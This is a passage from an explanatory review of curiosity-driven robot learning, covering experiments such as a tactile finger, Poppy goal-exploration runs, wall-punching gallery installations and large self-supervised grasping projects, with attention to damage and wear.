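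This is only partly reassuring, because the program stored toppling as a skill and kept using it. While the robot was looking for something new, two of its three ways of exploring still knocked the cup over. As on the play mat, the rewards included no penalty for damage, so the robot would have treated a full glass the same way.

The second reward even favours sudden changes of this kind. Kompella and colleagues compare toppling to a doorway between two stable states, with the cup upright or on its side. Breaking a glass is also a sudden change between stable states. A robot could hardly practise breaking a single glass, but it might if someone kept supplying new ones. By replacing the cup, the experimenter prevented toppling from ending the experiment and gave the robot the repetitions it needed to learn to topple.

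### A finger learns different kinds of touch

*Learning tactile skills through curious exploration* (Pape, Oddo and colleagues, 2012) used a human-sized robotic finger. Two motors moved its three joints through screws and tendons, and its tip had four tiny touch sensors under a soft covering with artificial fingerprints. Unlike the Katana arm, which had a ready-made way of placing a block, the finger was given no ready-made way of touching anything. The group placed one of five surfaces in front of it: two plastic gratings, paper, fine denim and coarse denim.

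The finger had eight possible actions, each lasting a third of a second and setting the torque at the base joint and the tension on the tendon that bent the other two joints. The program sorted the vibrations recorded during each movement into five groups and trained a separate skill to produce each group reliably. A higher-level program chose which skill to run. Its reward was the amount by which the skills' long-term success was changing, up or down. When this reward fell below a fixed value, the finger explored positions it had rarely visited.

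On all five surfaces, the finger learned to move freely without contact, to tap and to slide. Across the different set-ups, the group also saw it learn:

- hard and soft taps, and taps from different angles
- separate forward and backward slides
- movements that broke contact with the surface
- movements that bent the soft covering of the fingertip after contact
- on coarse denim, opening and closing movements that slightly bent the covering without touching the surface at all.

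The finger often first learned to tell free movement from tapping, and then to slide. While practising taps, it made many movements close to the surface, and some of these turned into slides. In the run that the group plotted in detail, on coarse denim, the skills settled after about 65 of 100 episodes. Each episode had at most 25 actions, so the whole run contained less than 15 minutes of movement.

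The researchers expected free movement, taps and slides. Before the learning runs, they programmed the finger to make 50 of each on every surface and checked that the sorting method could tell them apart with more than 90 per cent accuracy. They also fixed the number of groups at five. These choices made the expected movements easy to distinguish, but the program still had to find the motor commands that produced them. The bending of the fingertip's own covering is the clearest example of something the robot found through curiosity without a designer asking for it.

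When the group later rewarded the finger for identifying the surface in front of it, a program that already had the learned skills improved much faster than one that started without them.

### Wear, jams and pressing force

Pape and colleagues give one of the few accounts of wear in this early work. Some sensor channels gave less consistent readings than others, and the group's explanations include general wear and pieces of the soft covering stuck inside the sensor "after intensive use". After inspecting the signals, they used only the three best channels. They also mention stretching cables and changes in temperature and battery level. The program adapted to gradual changes by giving more weight to recent experience. But the group did not measure the wear or separate the effect of curious exploration from that of the scripted movements, so their account doesn't show whether curiosity wore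 the finger out faster than other use would have.

The finger also got stuck around episodes 75, 85 and 90, when faulty readings from the motor position sensors left it in a pose where the touch sensors kept producing the same kind of signal. The skill linked to that signal began to change, and because the reward counted any change, the program was rewarded for learning from the fault. At the end of each episode, an automatic reset moved the finger to a new position and the readings returned to normal. The program then gradually lost what it had learned from the fault.

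The stuck finger gave a repeatable signal, unlike the flickering light, so rewarding progress did not keep the program away from it. The reset ended each episode after a few seconds of movement. Without a reset, a stronger robot might keep driving a jammed joint as long as doing so earned reward.

The article gives no explicit limit on how hard the finger could press, but the eight fixed actions set one in practice, because the program could not command more torque or tension than the strongest of them supplied. Within that range, pressing harder could earn reward, since hard and soft taps felt different enough to become separate skills. The group reports no damage to the paper or the denim.

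## Robot arms that set their own goals

A robot arm can make a vast number of movements, most of which touch nothing. If it picks movements and learns what each one does, as the AIBO did, it can spend days learning that moving through empty air has no effect. In goal exploration, the robot instead picks a result, such as a joystick tilted to the left, and searches for a movement that produces it.

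Oudeyer and his later colleagues at Inria, the French computer science institute, ran this method for long periods on a small humanoid robot. Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017) described the first runs in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, and Forestier, Portelas and colleagues (2022) published a much larger set of runs under the same title.

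### One pass through the loop

The program remembers every movement it has tried and what each object did during it. Each object has its own goal space, which is the set of outcomes the robot can aim for with that object. One pass goes as follows:

1. The program picks an object, usually one on which it has been making progress, and then a random goal for that object.
2. It finds the stored movement that brought the object closest to this goal from a similar starting position.
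3. It changes that movement slightly at random and carries it out.
4. It records what every object did, including the ones it was not aiming at.

In one pass out of five, the program skips the random change and uses the result to measure learning progress:

r = ‖g − o(old)‖ − ‖g − o(new)‖

Here g is the goal, o(new) is the outcome just reached, and o(old) is the outcome of the earlier attempt whose goal and starting position were most similar to the current ones. r is positive if the robot gets closer to g than it did in that earlier attempt.

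Suppose the robot has made three movements, and a single number between −1 and 1 describes what each object did. The numbers are invented.

| Movement | Hand | Left joystick | Right joystick |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0 |

The program picks the left joystick and a goal of 0.60. Movement C missed this by 0.20, B by 0.25 and A by 0.60, so the program starts from C and varies it. The new movement, D, tilts the left joystick to 0.50, which is 0.10 from the goal. The arm also keeps swinging and knocks the right joystick to 0.15. No movement in memory had moved the right joystick, so the program will start from D the next time it picks a goal for that joystick.

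Later, on a pass without random changes, the goal for the left joystick is 0.52. The program repeats D, but the arm is slightly loose and the joystick stops at 0.49, missing the goal by 0.03. For the most similar earlier goal, 0.50, the robot made movement B and reached 0.35, which is 0.17 from the current goal. The program calculates r = 0.17 − 0.03 = 0.14 and includes it in its running average for the left joystick.

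The real program does the same with each object's whole path, sampled at several moments, and scales the distances so that it can compare objects.

The program also replays the stored movement exactly until the moment the target object started to move, and randomly varies only what comes after. Otherwise, most variations would miss the object. A simulated arm that Forestier and colleagues used for comparison moved a stick in 95 per cent of the attempts aimed at it when the program kept the start of the movement unchanged, and in 7 per cent when it did not. With the same rule, a real arm that has found a way to hit an object will keep hitting it in slightly different ways.

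### Two joysticks, a toy robot and a ball

The learner was a Poppy Torso, a 3D-printed humanoid upper body. It used only its left arm, which had four joints and a hook at the tip. Two joysticks stood within its reach, but only the right one controlled anything. It moved a Poppy Ergo, a small six-motor robot that served as a toy and could push a tennis ball around a circular arena. The ball lit a ring of lights when it moved fast, and set off a sound when it touched the edge of the arena. The pitch of the sound depended on where the ball touched.

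To make a sound, the robot therefore had to move its hand to the right joystick, steer the toy robot with it and knock the ball against the edge. The program had no information that some objects were tools for moving others. It treated the hand, the two joysticks, the toy robot, the ball, the light and the sound as seven separate things it might learn to control. It also had eight things on its list that it could not control, including a lamp, an out-of-reach button and the robot's disabled right hand.

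In the 2017 experiment, each run consisted of 5,000 five-second movements and took about ten hours. The group did 13 runs. For the 2022 article, they built six copies of the set-up and did 71 runs of 20,000 movements each, or about 1.4 million movements in all. At the 2017 pace, each of those runs would have taken about 40 hours, and all 71 would have taken nearly three weeks with six robots running around the clock.

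The runs compared six ways of choosing what to do:

- Choosing the object by learning progress, as in the loop above.
- Choosing the object at random.
- Following a fixed order that the engineers had designed, from the hand to the sound.
- Setting goals only for the ball.
- Setting goals for all the objects at once, such as the ball here and the joystick there.
- Making random movements with no goals.

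For each method, the table gives the median share of each object's possible end positions that the robot had produced by the end of a run. The group measured this share by dividing the positions into a grid and counting the cells reached.

| | Learning progress | Random object | Fixed order | Ball only | All at once | Random movements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 23 | 16 | 12 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
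| Hand | 23% | 24% | 22% | 19% | 21% | 24% |
| Left joystick | 22% | 18% | 26% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 4.7% |
| Right joystick | 18% | 11% | 17% | 0.4% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Toy robot | 1.7% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Ball | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Light | 3.6% | 1.8% | 2.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Sound | 2.8% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The grid had 10,000 cells, so 1.1 per cent for the ball is about 110 different positions. The ball may never have been able to reach many of the cells, which would help explain the low percentages.

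The robots that set goals only for the ball hardly ever moved it, though an engineer who wanted a robot to push a ball might well have chosen this method. They had no stored movement that affected the ball, so they had nothing to vary, and they didn't practise with either joystick. The robots that also practised with apparently irrelevant objects did far better.

The evidence that learning progress itself helps is weaker. Choosing objects by learning progress beat choosing them at random on both joysticks, the ball, the light and the sound. All the differences were statistically significant, though the one for the ball was very small. In the 2017 report, Forestier and colleagues could not distinguish the two methods with three runs of each. Most of the benefit seems to come from having separate goals for each object and reusing every result.

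### From the hand to the ball

Progress was highest for the hand at first, because the hand moves whenever the arm does. In most runs the left joystick came next, since it was easier to reach, and then the right joystick. While practising with the joysticks, the robot found that it could move the toy robot and the ball, and some robots later found the light and the sound.

Forestier and colleagues measured how each discovery depended on the one before it. In the 2022 runs, a random movement had about a 2.9 per cent chance of moving the left joystick. When the robot aimed at goals for the left joystick, it had a 3.3 per cent chance of moving the right one, and when it aimed at goals for the right joystick, it had a 23 per cent chance of moving the toy robot. Other ways of moving the toy robot almost never worked. Movement D in the worked example was an accident of this kind, and a robot that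 makes thousands of movements near the left joystick will have many of them.

This order came partly from the physical setup. The joysticks were fixed in place, and one of them controlled the toy robot, so any method that reached the sound had to go through the same steps. The program contributed by staying with each object long enough to find the next one by chance, without a person deciding when to move on.

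The robot did not lose interest in its hand as quickly as simulated versions did, and it went on practising arm movements for their own sake even after it could move the ball. The group explains that the goals were whole paths, so there were always more hand paths to learn. According to the article, the arm touched the right joystick more often than the left because the right one also moved other things. Nearly all of the arm's useful hits were probably on the two joysticks, since it could not reach the toy robot or the ball directly.

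### Goals for things the robot could not move

Six of the eight uncontrollable objects never moved, so their old and new outcomes are always the same and r is zero. The other two moved at random. In the 2022 runs, they were extra Ergo robots standing between the set-ups. For these two, the new outcome is about as likely to be further from the goal as closer to it, so the average progress stays low.

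The articles report how much progress the robot registered on these objects, but not how many of its attempts went to them. The published rule for choosing an object allows an estimate. In 20 per cent of passes, the program picks one of the 15 objects at random, each with equal probability. Eight of the 15 are uncontrollable, so these random picks alone send about 11 per cent of all attempts to them.

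In the other 80 per cent of passes, an object is eligible only if its average progress is above zero. Each eligible object then gets a weight of

exp(r / Σr)

where r is its own average progress and Σr is the total for all objects. This formula flattens the differences. An object with almost no progress gets a weight of 1, and an object with all of the progress gets only 2.7. If the averages for the two randomly moving robots happen to be slightly positive while the robot is progressing on all seven controllable things, each of the two receives at least 7 per cent of all attempts. Together with the 11 per cent, that makes about a quarter.

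So the robot probably spent between a tenth and a quarter of its attempts on things it could not affect, depending on the values of the random averages, and perhaps more early in a run, when it was making progress on few objects. Forestier and colleagues write that robots choosing by learning progress ignore such objects. For the physical robot, it would be safer to say that it chooses them less often. The direct comparison of exploration with and without distracting objects was done in simulation, where adding them slowed the robots that picked objects at random but not those that followed learning progress.

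Even when the program wastes an attempt on a goal for a lamp, the arm carries out a variation on an earlier movement, and the program records what happened to the joysticks. The main drawbacks are lost time and wear.

### A real arm and a virtual ball

Goal exploration makes a robot hit objects much more often, as another experiment from the same laboratory shows. In *Reusing Motor Commands to Learn Object Interaction*, Benureau, Fudal and Oudeyer (2014) gave a six-motor arm 1,000 movements to learn how to push a cube or a ball. The first 300 movements were random. After that, nine in ten had a goal, a place to push the object to. The program chose its goals at random and did not measure learning progress, so it had no intrinsic reward in the strict sense, but what it had learned did determine how it moved.

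In a fully simulated version of the experiment, random movements hit the ball about 3 per cent of the time, and movements aimed at a goal hit it more than 85 per cent of the time. At those rates, a run of 1,000 movements would include about 550 collisions, compared with about 30 if every movement were random.

The physical arm moved with nothing in front of it, and its collisions with objects were simulated. Cameras tracked a reflective marker on the tip of the arm 120 times a second. A computer then replayed the marker's path in a simulator that contained a virtual cube or ball, 45 mm across, inside a walled box, and calculated where the object would have gone. The motors, friction and small errors of movement were real.

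Benureau and colleagues list several reasons for this arrangement. The robot never collides with anything, measuring the object's motion needs no extra equipment, new objects are easy to invent, and other laboratories can reproduce the set-up. They do not mention resets, but a virtual ball can also return to its starting place without anyone moving it.

The paper acknowledges that the simulated impact poorly matches a real one and that the arm feels no resistance. Both problems get worse when a movement presses the object into the floor. With a real object, the arm would stall or strain in that situation, but here it carried on as if the object were not there. The experiment therefore gives good evidence about how a real arm explores, but not about what it would have broken.

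The main purpose was to test whether a robot could use its experience with one object to explore another. After practising with one object, the arm repeated some of the movements that had produced varied results, this time with the other object. This helped a great deal early on. The advantage lasted when the new object was the cube, but disappeared after about 400 movements when it was the ball. Earlier experience could also bias how the robot handled the new object. In simulation, a robot that had mostly pushed the cube to the left also pushed the ball mostly to the left, a tendency that was much weaker in a robot without that experience.

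### How the arms avoided damage and lost objects

| Risk | Poppy robot with joysticks | Six-motor arm with virtual objects |
|---|---|---|
| The arm hits itself | The engineers limited the joint angles to make this unlikely | The program checked each movement beforehand and cut it off just before a collision |
| The arm stops in an awkward pose | It returned to rest after every movement | Every movement began and ended in the same pose |
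| An object ends up out of reach | The joysticks sprang back, the ball rolled down a slope towards the centre, and the toy robot's rotation went back to zero every 40 movements | The object existed only in the simulator |
| Parts wear out | Not discussed | The joint sensors were "particularly subject to wear and tear" |

None of these experiments needed a person to put objects back, which made runs of 20,000 movements practical. The iCub's cup, by contrast, stayed where it fell until someone stood it up. Gravity brought the tennis ball back down the slope, so it stayed within reach without a tether that would have limited how it rolled.

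The slope did not return the ball to exactly the same spot, and the toy robot stayed where the last movement had left it, so earlier movements could affect later ones, unlike on the AIBO's mat. To account for this, the program measured the angles of the ball and the toy robot before each movement and looked for stored movements that had started from a similar position. Forestier and colleagues warn that this would work less well if only a few goals could be reached from any given starting position. A ball that could roll away for good would be an extreme case of that problem.

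Forestier and colleagues limited the joint angles to make self-collision unlikely, but it was still possible because they left the arm enough freedom to reach above and partly behind its shoulder. They do not report whether it ever happened. Neither version of the study mentions an overheated or broken motor, or a lost ball. Six robots making 1.4 million movements might be expected to need some repairs, but a paper about learning methods could easily leave them out.

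The robots' low energy use suggests that they worked gently. According to the 2017 report, all their motors together used about 1.8 kilowatt-hours during the entire experiment, or an average of 14 watts over roughly 130 hours for the humanoid and the toy robot combined. Power may have peaked briefly, but with an average this low, the motors were not straining against an obstacle for long.

The range of movements that the program could command limited what the robot did, as it did for the tactile finger. The goals gave no protection, because the program picked them at random from everything the engineers' description of an object allowed, including impossible ones such as moving the hand from side to side extremely fast. When given an impossible goal, the robot repeated and varied the fastest suitable movement it already had.

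In principle, goals can include safety. Forestier and colleagues give the example of a wheeled robot that sets itself the goal of pushing a ball by a displacement d(g), and scores each attempt as

R = α·exp(−‖d(g) − d₁‖²) + β·d₂ + (1 − α − β)·exp(−d₃²)

where d₁ is how far and in which direction the ball moved, d₂ is the smallest distance the robot kept from the walls, and d₃ is the energy it used. A large β rewards keeping clear of the walls. Neither the AIBO's reward nor the iCub's had such a term. But in this scheme the robot chooses α and β along with the displacement, so it would also set itself goals with β at zero and drive as close to the walls as it liked. A designer who wanted protection would have to fix a minimum for β. The Poppy experiments did not use such goals, and their scores depended only on how close an object came to its target path.

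### How much of this work ran on real robots

The best-known goal exploration algorithm is SAGG-RIAC (Self-Adaptive Goal Generation with Robust Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity), which Baranes and Oudeyer (2013) presented in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*. It divides the space of goals into regions and compares progress among them, much as the AIBO's program did with movements. The article also includes a study of a four-legged robot that learned to walk in every direction, which Oudeyer describes as a physical simulation in *Curiosity, intrinsic motivation and information seeking in the self-organization of cognitive development*. The walking results therefore aren't evidence of what a real robot did, although later papers cite them as a robotics result.

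The Poppy robot's program also started with a list of objects and a measurement of each one's position, which a robot in an ordinary room would lack. Forestier and colleagues acknowledge this and cite 2018 studies by Péré, Laversanne-Finot and others that, in simulation, replaced the list with goals learned from camera images. They also credit two later projects with using goals learned from images on real robot arms, though with a different kind of learning program. A robot that learns its goals from images may not separate the ball from its surroundings, and would then lose the advantage that separate goals gave in the Poppy runs.

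Rayyes (2023), in *Intrinsic motivation learning for real robot applications*, argues that most research on intrinsic motivation has stayed in simulation because the methods need too many trials for real hardware. She criticises the Poppy study's use of random movements as inefficient. This criticism is only partly fair. Most of the robot's movements were variations on ones that had already come close to a goal, and the runs that used only random movements were among the worst. But in the 2022 runs, random movements were better at finding the left joystick than movements aimed at placing the hand, which had only a 0.2 per cent chance of touching it.

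In Rayyes's own method, a robot chooses goals using two signals. One is a high error, which leads it to difficult goals, such as those near the edge of its reach. The other, which she calls a forgetting factor, rises when the robot gets worse at something it used to do well, so that it goes back and practises. Rayyes combined this with mental replay, in which a program learns repeatedly from stored experience instead of making new movements. She writes that combining the two signals in her 2020 work let physical robots learn without practising in simulation first. Her article does not give the number of trials or hours, so the amount of training cannot be compared with that of the Poppy runs.

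Both reasons could have side effects on a machine that wears out. An arm at the edge of its reach is almost fully stretched, which can put more load on its joints. A robot may get worse at a task because it has forgotten how to do it or because a joint has come loose, and the forgetting factor rises in both cases. More practice will help if the robot has only forgotten, but if the joint is failing, the same reward will make the robot use it more.

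## Curious robots left running in galleries

The longest Poppy runs lasted about 40 hours each in a laboratory, but two art installations ran curious robots in public for weeks or months. In Zwischenräume (German for "spaces in between"), robots hidden behind a gallery wall hammered holes through it. In Ergo-Robots, a group of robots in a giant egg explored toys and made sounds at visitors. The makers documented both works mainly as exhibits, so the records contain dates, photographs and descriptions of behaviour but very few measurements.

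### Robots behind the wall

Petra Gemeinboeck, an artist, and Rob Saunders, an AI researcher, first showed their installation Zwischenräume in Vienna in June 2010. They built a temporary wall that looked like the gallery's own and mounted robots in the gap between the two, and visitors saw only a cosy living room. *Other Ways Of Knowing* reports that each robot moved across the plane of the wall and carried a hammer, a camera and a contact microphone, which picks up vibrations from a surface.

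The artists kept revising the work until 2012 and then built a successor, Accomplice. Saunders and Gemeinboeck's paper *Accomplice* describes each robot as a carriage on a two-metre vertical slide, which moved along a horizontal rail seven or eight metres long. The robot could reach up to 16 square metres of wall and had a motorised punch instead of a hammer. Two robots could share a wall and make changes in each other's areas.

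### How the program chose where to look and hit

The program reduced each camera image to its colours, shapes and motion. It compared the result with a self-organising map, a limited set of typical images that the program builds up from experience. An image's novelty was its distance from the typical images in the map. After each comparison, the program shifted the closest typical image slightly towards the new one, so a repeated sight became less novel.

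The program also computed surprise, a measure close to prediction error, which was high when an image was unexpected for a known place or after a particular action. Novelty has a third meaning here, since it measures neither how rare an event is nor how wrong a prediction was.

In Zwischenräume, the reward for novelty followed a Wundt curve, a hump-shaped function that psychologists use to describe how people like moderate novelty more than very low or very high novelty. One way to produce such a curve is to subtract one S-shaped function from another:

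H(n) = 1/(1 + exp(−20(n − 0.3))) − 1/(1 + exp(−20(n − 0.7)))

Here n is novelty on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants and the values in the table are invented.

| What the camera sees | Novelty | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bare plasterboard, seen many times | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| A fresh dent beside an old one | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| A visitor, seen through a hole for the first time | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| The same visitor a few images later | 0.50 | 0.96 |
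| The same visitor after many images | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The curve gives some protection against a noise trap, because images that are very different from all earlier ones produce little reward. Random images that differ only moderately would still produce reward until the map contained something close to each of them.

To turn rewards into behaviour, the program used Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. It keeps a value Q for each action in each situation and updates it after every step:

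Q ← Q + α(r + γQ′ − Q)

In this formula, r is the reward just received, Q′ is the value of the best action available next, and α and γ are constants between 0 and 1. The term γQ′ lets an action gain value from what it makes possible later. So a first blow that barely marks the plasterboard can become worthwhile if a few more blows nearby open a hole.

### What happened to the wall

*SCHAURAUM Angewandte* (Gemeinböck and Saunders, 2010), the listing for the Vienna show, gives its dates as 9 June to 27 July and its opening hours as 10 a.m. to 10 p.m. The robots worked only from 9 to 26 June, according to the venue's page, *robococo* (Digitale Kunst, 2010). The organisers then removed them and left the damaged wall on display with a video. If the robots ran only during opening hours, they ran for at most 216 hours over those 18 days.

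Photographs and the month-long display of the wall clearly show that the robots broke it. The artists describe cracks, holes and scars, and published a photograph taken two weeks into the show. They do not report how many holes the robots made, how much plasterboard came off, or how the damage grew from day to day. In the listing, written for the opening, they predicted that the robots would eventually "un-wall the wall" and expose themselves, but this is not a reported result.

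One robot saved an image whenever its reward passed a fixed threshold, and these images are the closest thing to a log. They show lettering on the plasterboard, then dents and holes, and finally visitors. They support the artists' account that the robot earned reward from its own marks, but they don't show how it divided its time.

Some of the damage came from the robots knocking on the wall with their hammers to signal to each other. Gemeinboeck and Saunders write that these knocks were gentler but caused "serious injuries to the wall's skin over time". In Accomplice, each robot compared the rhythms it heard with its own and adopted the ones that were new to it. The artists report that robots across a gallery came to use similar rhythms, which kept changing. A hole in either work could therefore have come from exploring, signalling or both, and the published accounts do not separate them.

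The robots in Accomplice could also affect each other through the wall, because each robot's punching gave its neighbour new things to see. The artists say both robots kept returning to the areas they shared. That would concentrate the damage there, but the artists give no map of it.

Saunders and Gemeinboeck's strongest claim about learning is that the robots discovered how to work plasterboard, for example by making small movements between punches. They also saw robots continue along the ragged edges of existing holes. Both behaviours fit the reward, since a slightly larger hole looks similar but not identical to the last image, and Q-learning can connect several blows. But these are the makers' observations, unsupported by a learning curve or a count of successful blows.

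Looking further ahead might have protected a toy on the AIBO's mat for a time, but it gave the robots on this wall a reason to keep breaking things. Undamaged plasterboard soon stopped being novel, and each new hole changed the view.

### Visitors at the holes

In *The Machine as Autonomous Performer*, Bown, Gemeinboeck and Saunders describe how people behaved around Accomplice. The banging, the flying bits of wall and the dust on the floor attracted visitors or made them uneasy. Once they realised there were machines in the wall, many moved close, looked into the holes and waited for a camera to turn towards them. The robots looked at them for a while and then went back to knocking or punching.

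*Accomplice*, a text from FACT, an arts centre that showed the work, describes the robots as following onlookers through the space to relieve their own "boredom". In the program, boredom can only mean that familiar images earned little reward. The makers' account, in which the robots soon turned away, fits the reward better, because the image of a person who stays in view becomes familiar. The 2010 version processed faces as well as colours and movement, so its designers may have given people some extra prominence.

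None of this came from a controlled study. Bown and colleagues call their evaluation informal, and the artists redesigned the robots between versions after watching audiences. The first version of Zwischenräume behaved more like a human, the second was deliberately expressionless, and the third was meant to have some ability to express curiosity. A robot's styling, as well as its reward, could therefore have made it seem curious to visitors. Saunders and Gemeinboeck planned two gallery studies, in the UK and China, that would match the robots' actions to visitors' movements.

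The main protection in both works was an expendable, temporary wall. It took the damage, and slides and rails kept the robots inside it. But visitors put their faces near openings that a punch might still be enlarging, and neither paper on Accomplice describes a sensor or rule that stopped the punch when someone came close.

### Curiosity or the hammer?

The holes alone are weak evidence of curiosity, because a robot that hit the wall at random would also have made holes, and the artists report no comparison with one. A difference in the pattern of blows would be better evidence, for example if they clustered around recent damage or became rarer while a visitor was in view. The artists describe this kind of behaviour but do not measure it.

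The robots also had few other ways of finding anything new, since they could only move the camera along a nearly blank surface or hit it. Between 2010 and 2012 the artists tried a hammer, a chisel and a punch with the same control program, and found that the robots' behaviour depended on the tool. All three tools break plasterboard, so the comparison does not show what the program would have done with a gentler one.

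*Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction with Embodied Creative Systems* (Saunders, Chee and Gemeinboeck, 2013) describes another project by the same artists, small mobile robots called Curious Whispers that had speakers and microphones instead of hammers. Each robot listened for songs that were new to it, composed variations and played the ones it rated as interesting. People could join in with a three-button synthesiser. The researchers filmed six participants in sessions of a few minutes, then interviewed them. Several participants tried to teach a robot a tune, and one began copying the robot's songs instead.

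These robots were also rewarded for novelty, and they produced songs. Their program was much simpler than the one in the wall, so comparing the two projects does not isolate the tool's effect. Still, the comparison suggests that rewarding novelty need not lead to breakage when a robot has a harmless way to make something new.

Zwischenräume is better evidence for a narrower point, that a novelty reward can keep a robot breaking something as long as the damage keeps changing what it sees. The artists wanted this, and described robots that mark and wound their environment. In a building where damage to the wall mattered, the same reward would have needed a separate limit on what the robots could do.

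### Ergo-Robots in Paris

The Flowers team at Inria, which also did the Poppy experiments, made Ergo-Robots with the University of Bordeaux and the film-maker David Lynch. *Mathematics*, the Poppy project's page on the installation, lists it as running from 21 October 2011 to 18 March 2012 at the Fondation Cartier, a contemporary art museum in Paris. That is 150 days, about eight times as long as the robots ran in Vienna. The page mentions "a tribe" of robots but doesn't give a number.

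Lynch designed the robots' heads, their toys and the egg. The robots explored nearby objects and how their own sounds affected people. Visitors responded with gestures, which the robots perceived with a 3D camera. The robots could also learn gestures by imitation and learn words along with the objects those words named. The makers write that these exchanges gradually organised themselves into a new system of communication. That is a much larger claim than Oudeyer and Kaplan made for their two AIBOs, and there is no data for it on the project page.

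The page also gives no formula for the robots' curiosity. If they used learning progress, the group's usual reward, a toy that always moved the same way would have held their attention only briefly. Visitors would have held it longer, because a sound that made one group wave might have no effect on the next, so a robot's predictions could get worse and then improve again as the crowd changed. A robot might earn reward for relearning much the same thing every day. A log of what the robots did over the five months could have shown whether this happened.

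Before the opening, Fondation Cartier's *Mathematics* described the robots' presence as an experiment in itself that would help the scientists advance their research. The project page instead reports benefits for hardware. The installation let the team try out 3D printing and a robot shape that became the Poppy Ergo, the small robot later used as the Poppy humanoid's toy. In 2013, Oudeyer and colleagues still called a month of skill learning a long-term goal, which suggests that they did not think the exhibition had achieved it.

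### Hardware for a five-month run

The main claim about endurance, that the installation ran curiosity and interaction programs "continuously for 5 months", comes from *A Robotic Platform for Scalable Life-Long Learning Experiments*, the abstract of a talk by the Flowers group. The exhibition dates support the five months, but the abstract gives no daily hours, so the installation may have stopped at night and for repairs.

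According to the abstract, the platform was robust, compliant and easy to repair, whereas most low-cost robots were too fragile for such experiments. A compliant robot gives way when pushed, which reduces the force on its gears and on anyone who touches it. The group used the same platform for Acroban, a humanoid that children could physically handle. Easy repair would have been useful in a museum, where a broken joint could leave an exhibit idle for days.

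These are descriptions of a design. Neither the abstract nor the project page lists failed motors, replaced parts or days lost, so neither source shows whether anything broke. An "easily repairable" robot could complete a five-month exhibition even if it needed a new motor every week.

More recent installations have used mechanical protection that is easier to assess. *Real-time Learning and Evolution in Robotic Art Installations* (2026) describes robots that learn by trial and error, though not necessarily from a curiosity reward. Two of the works, Vessels and Morphosis, use round bodies so that the robots cannot tangle, fall over or get stuck. In a third, Open-Ended Ensemble, robotic tentacles can twist completely around each other, but magnetic joints slip before the torque is high enough to destroy the mechanism, whatever movements the learning program produces.

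People nearby were a source of new experience for both the Vienna and Paris robots. The Vienna robots were inside a wall and had to make holes in it before their cameras could see anyone. The Ergo-Robots in Paris had visitors in front of them from the first day and could get a reaction by making a sound. Their surroundings also kept changing as people came and went, while each hole left the Vienna robots with less wall to break.

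## Mass pushing, poking and grasping without a curiosity reward

The gallery robots ran for weeks, but their makers published no count of what they hit. Between 2015 and 2018, several laboratories did keep count as their robot arms grasped, poked and pushed objects thousands of times with little supervision. Most of these arms acted at random or chose the action that a learned score rated most likely to succeed, although people often call them curious and one of the papers has the word in its title. The laboratories' records show what happens to objects and machines when an arm makes contact all day, whatever the reason.

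Three of the five best-known projects used Baxter, a two-armed robot. In *Supersizing Self-supervision* (2015), Pinto and Gupta had a Baxter grasp at objects on a cluttered table to learn where to hold them. In *Learning to Poke by Poking* (2016), Agrawal, Nair and colleagues had a Baxter poke objects with a finger so that a program could learn how the objects move. In *The Curious Robot* (2016), Pinto, Gandhi and colleagues added pushes and pokes to the earlier grasps and trained an image-recognition program on all of them.

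In the largest project, Levine, Pastor and colleagues at Google kept up to 14 robot arms grasping for two months (*Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning*, 2016). In the shortest, Zeng, Song and colleagues used a single arm, which learned to push blocks apart so that it could pick them up (*Learning Synergies between Pushing and Grasping with Self-supervised Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2018).

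| Project | Robot | Contacts attempted | Time | How it chose actions | How it labelled outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinto and Gupta | Baxter | 50,567 grasps | 700 hours | At random, later by predicted success | Force sensor in the gripper after lifting |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Baxter | Over 100,000 pokes | Over 400 hours | Random point on an object, random direction and length | Images before and after |
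| Pinto and colleagues | Baxter | 5,472 pushes and 1,372 pokes, plus 40,287 reused grasps | None given in the methods | Scripted movements with random settings | Images before and after a push, pressure during a poke |
| Levine and colleagues | 6 to 14 arms | About 800,000 grasps | Two months | About half at random, the rest mostly by predicted success | Gripper opening, and images before and after a drop |
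| Zeng and colleagues | One UR5 arm | Under 2,000 pushes and grasps | About 5.5 hours | By predicted reward, with a random share falling from 50 to 10 per cent | Gripper opening, and change in a height map |

*The Curious Robot* is known for its more than 130,000 data points, of which 6,844 are new contacts. The rest are 84,430 pairs of images and the 40,287 random grasps from Pinto and Gupta's project.

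### Random targets, aimed at objects

All of the Baxters used cameras to help choose where to move. Pinto and Gupta's program compared the camera image with one of the empty table, found the regions that contained something, and picked one at random. The arm moved to 25 cm above that region. The program then chose a random point in the region and a random angle for the gripper, and the arm tried to grasp there and lift.

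Agrawal and colleagues found that when the robot poked at random points in its view, most pokes hit nothing. They therefore used a depth camera to find points on objects, then randomly chose one of those points and the direction and length of the poke. In Pinto and colleagues' project, the program located the object before every push.

Later in their project, Pinto and Gupta used a learned score to guide the choice of grasps, which had been purely random. Before each grasp, their program took 800 random patches of the image and estimated how likely a grasp on each patch was to succeed at each of 18 gripper angles. It then chose among the 14,400 combinations at random, favouring those with high scores. The success rate rose from 8 per cent to 38 per cent.

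The failures in this second stage were also more useful. They were mostly grasps that the program had predicted would succeed, and about 2,000 of them improved its predictions more than 20,000 random grasps had. A curiosity reward is meant to produce this kind of experience directly. Here it was a by-product of trying grasps that were predicted to succeed, because those predictions were often wrong.

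In *The Curious Robot*, what the robot learned did not influence which actions it took. *Curious Representation Learning for Embodied Intelligence* (2021) presents a program that earns reward for images its vision model handles badly, and contrasts it with earlier robot studies in which people designed the interactions or a program generated them at random.

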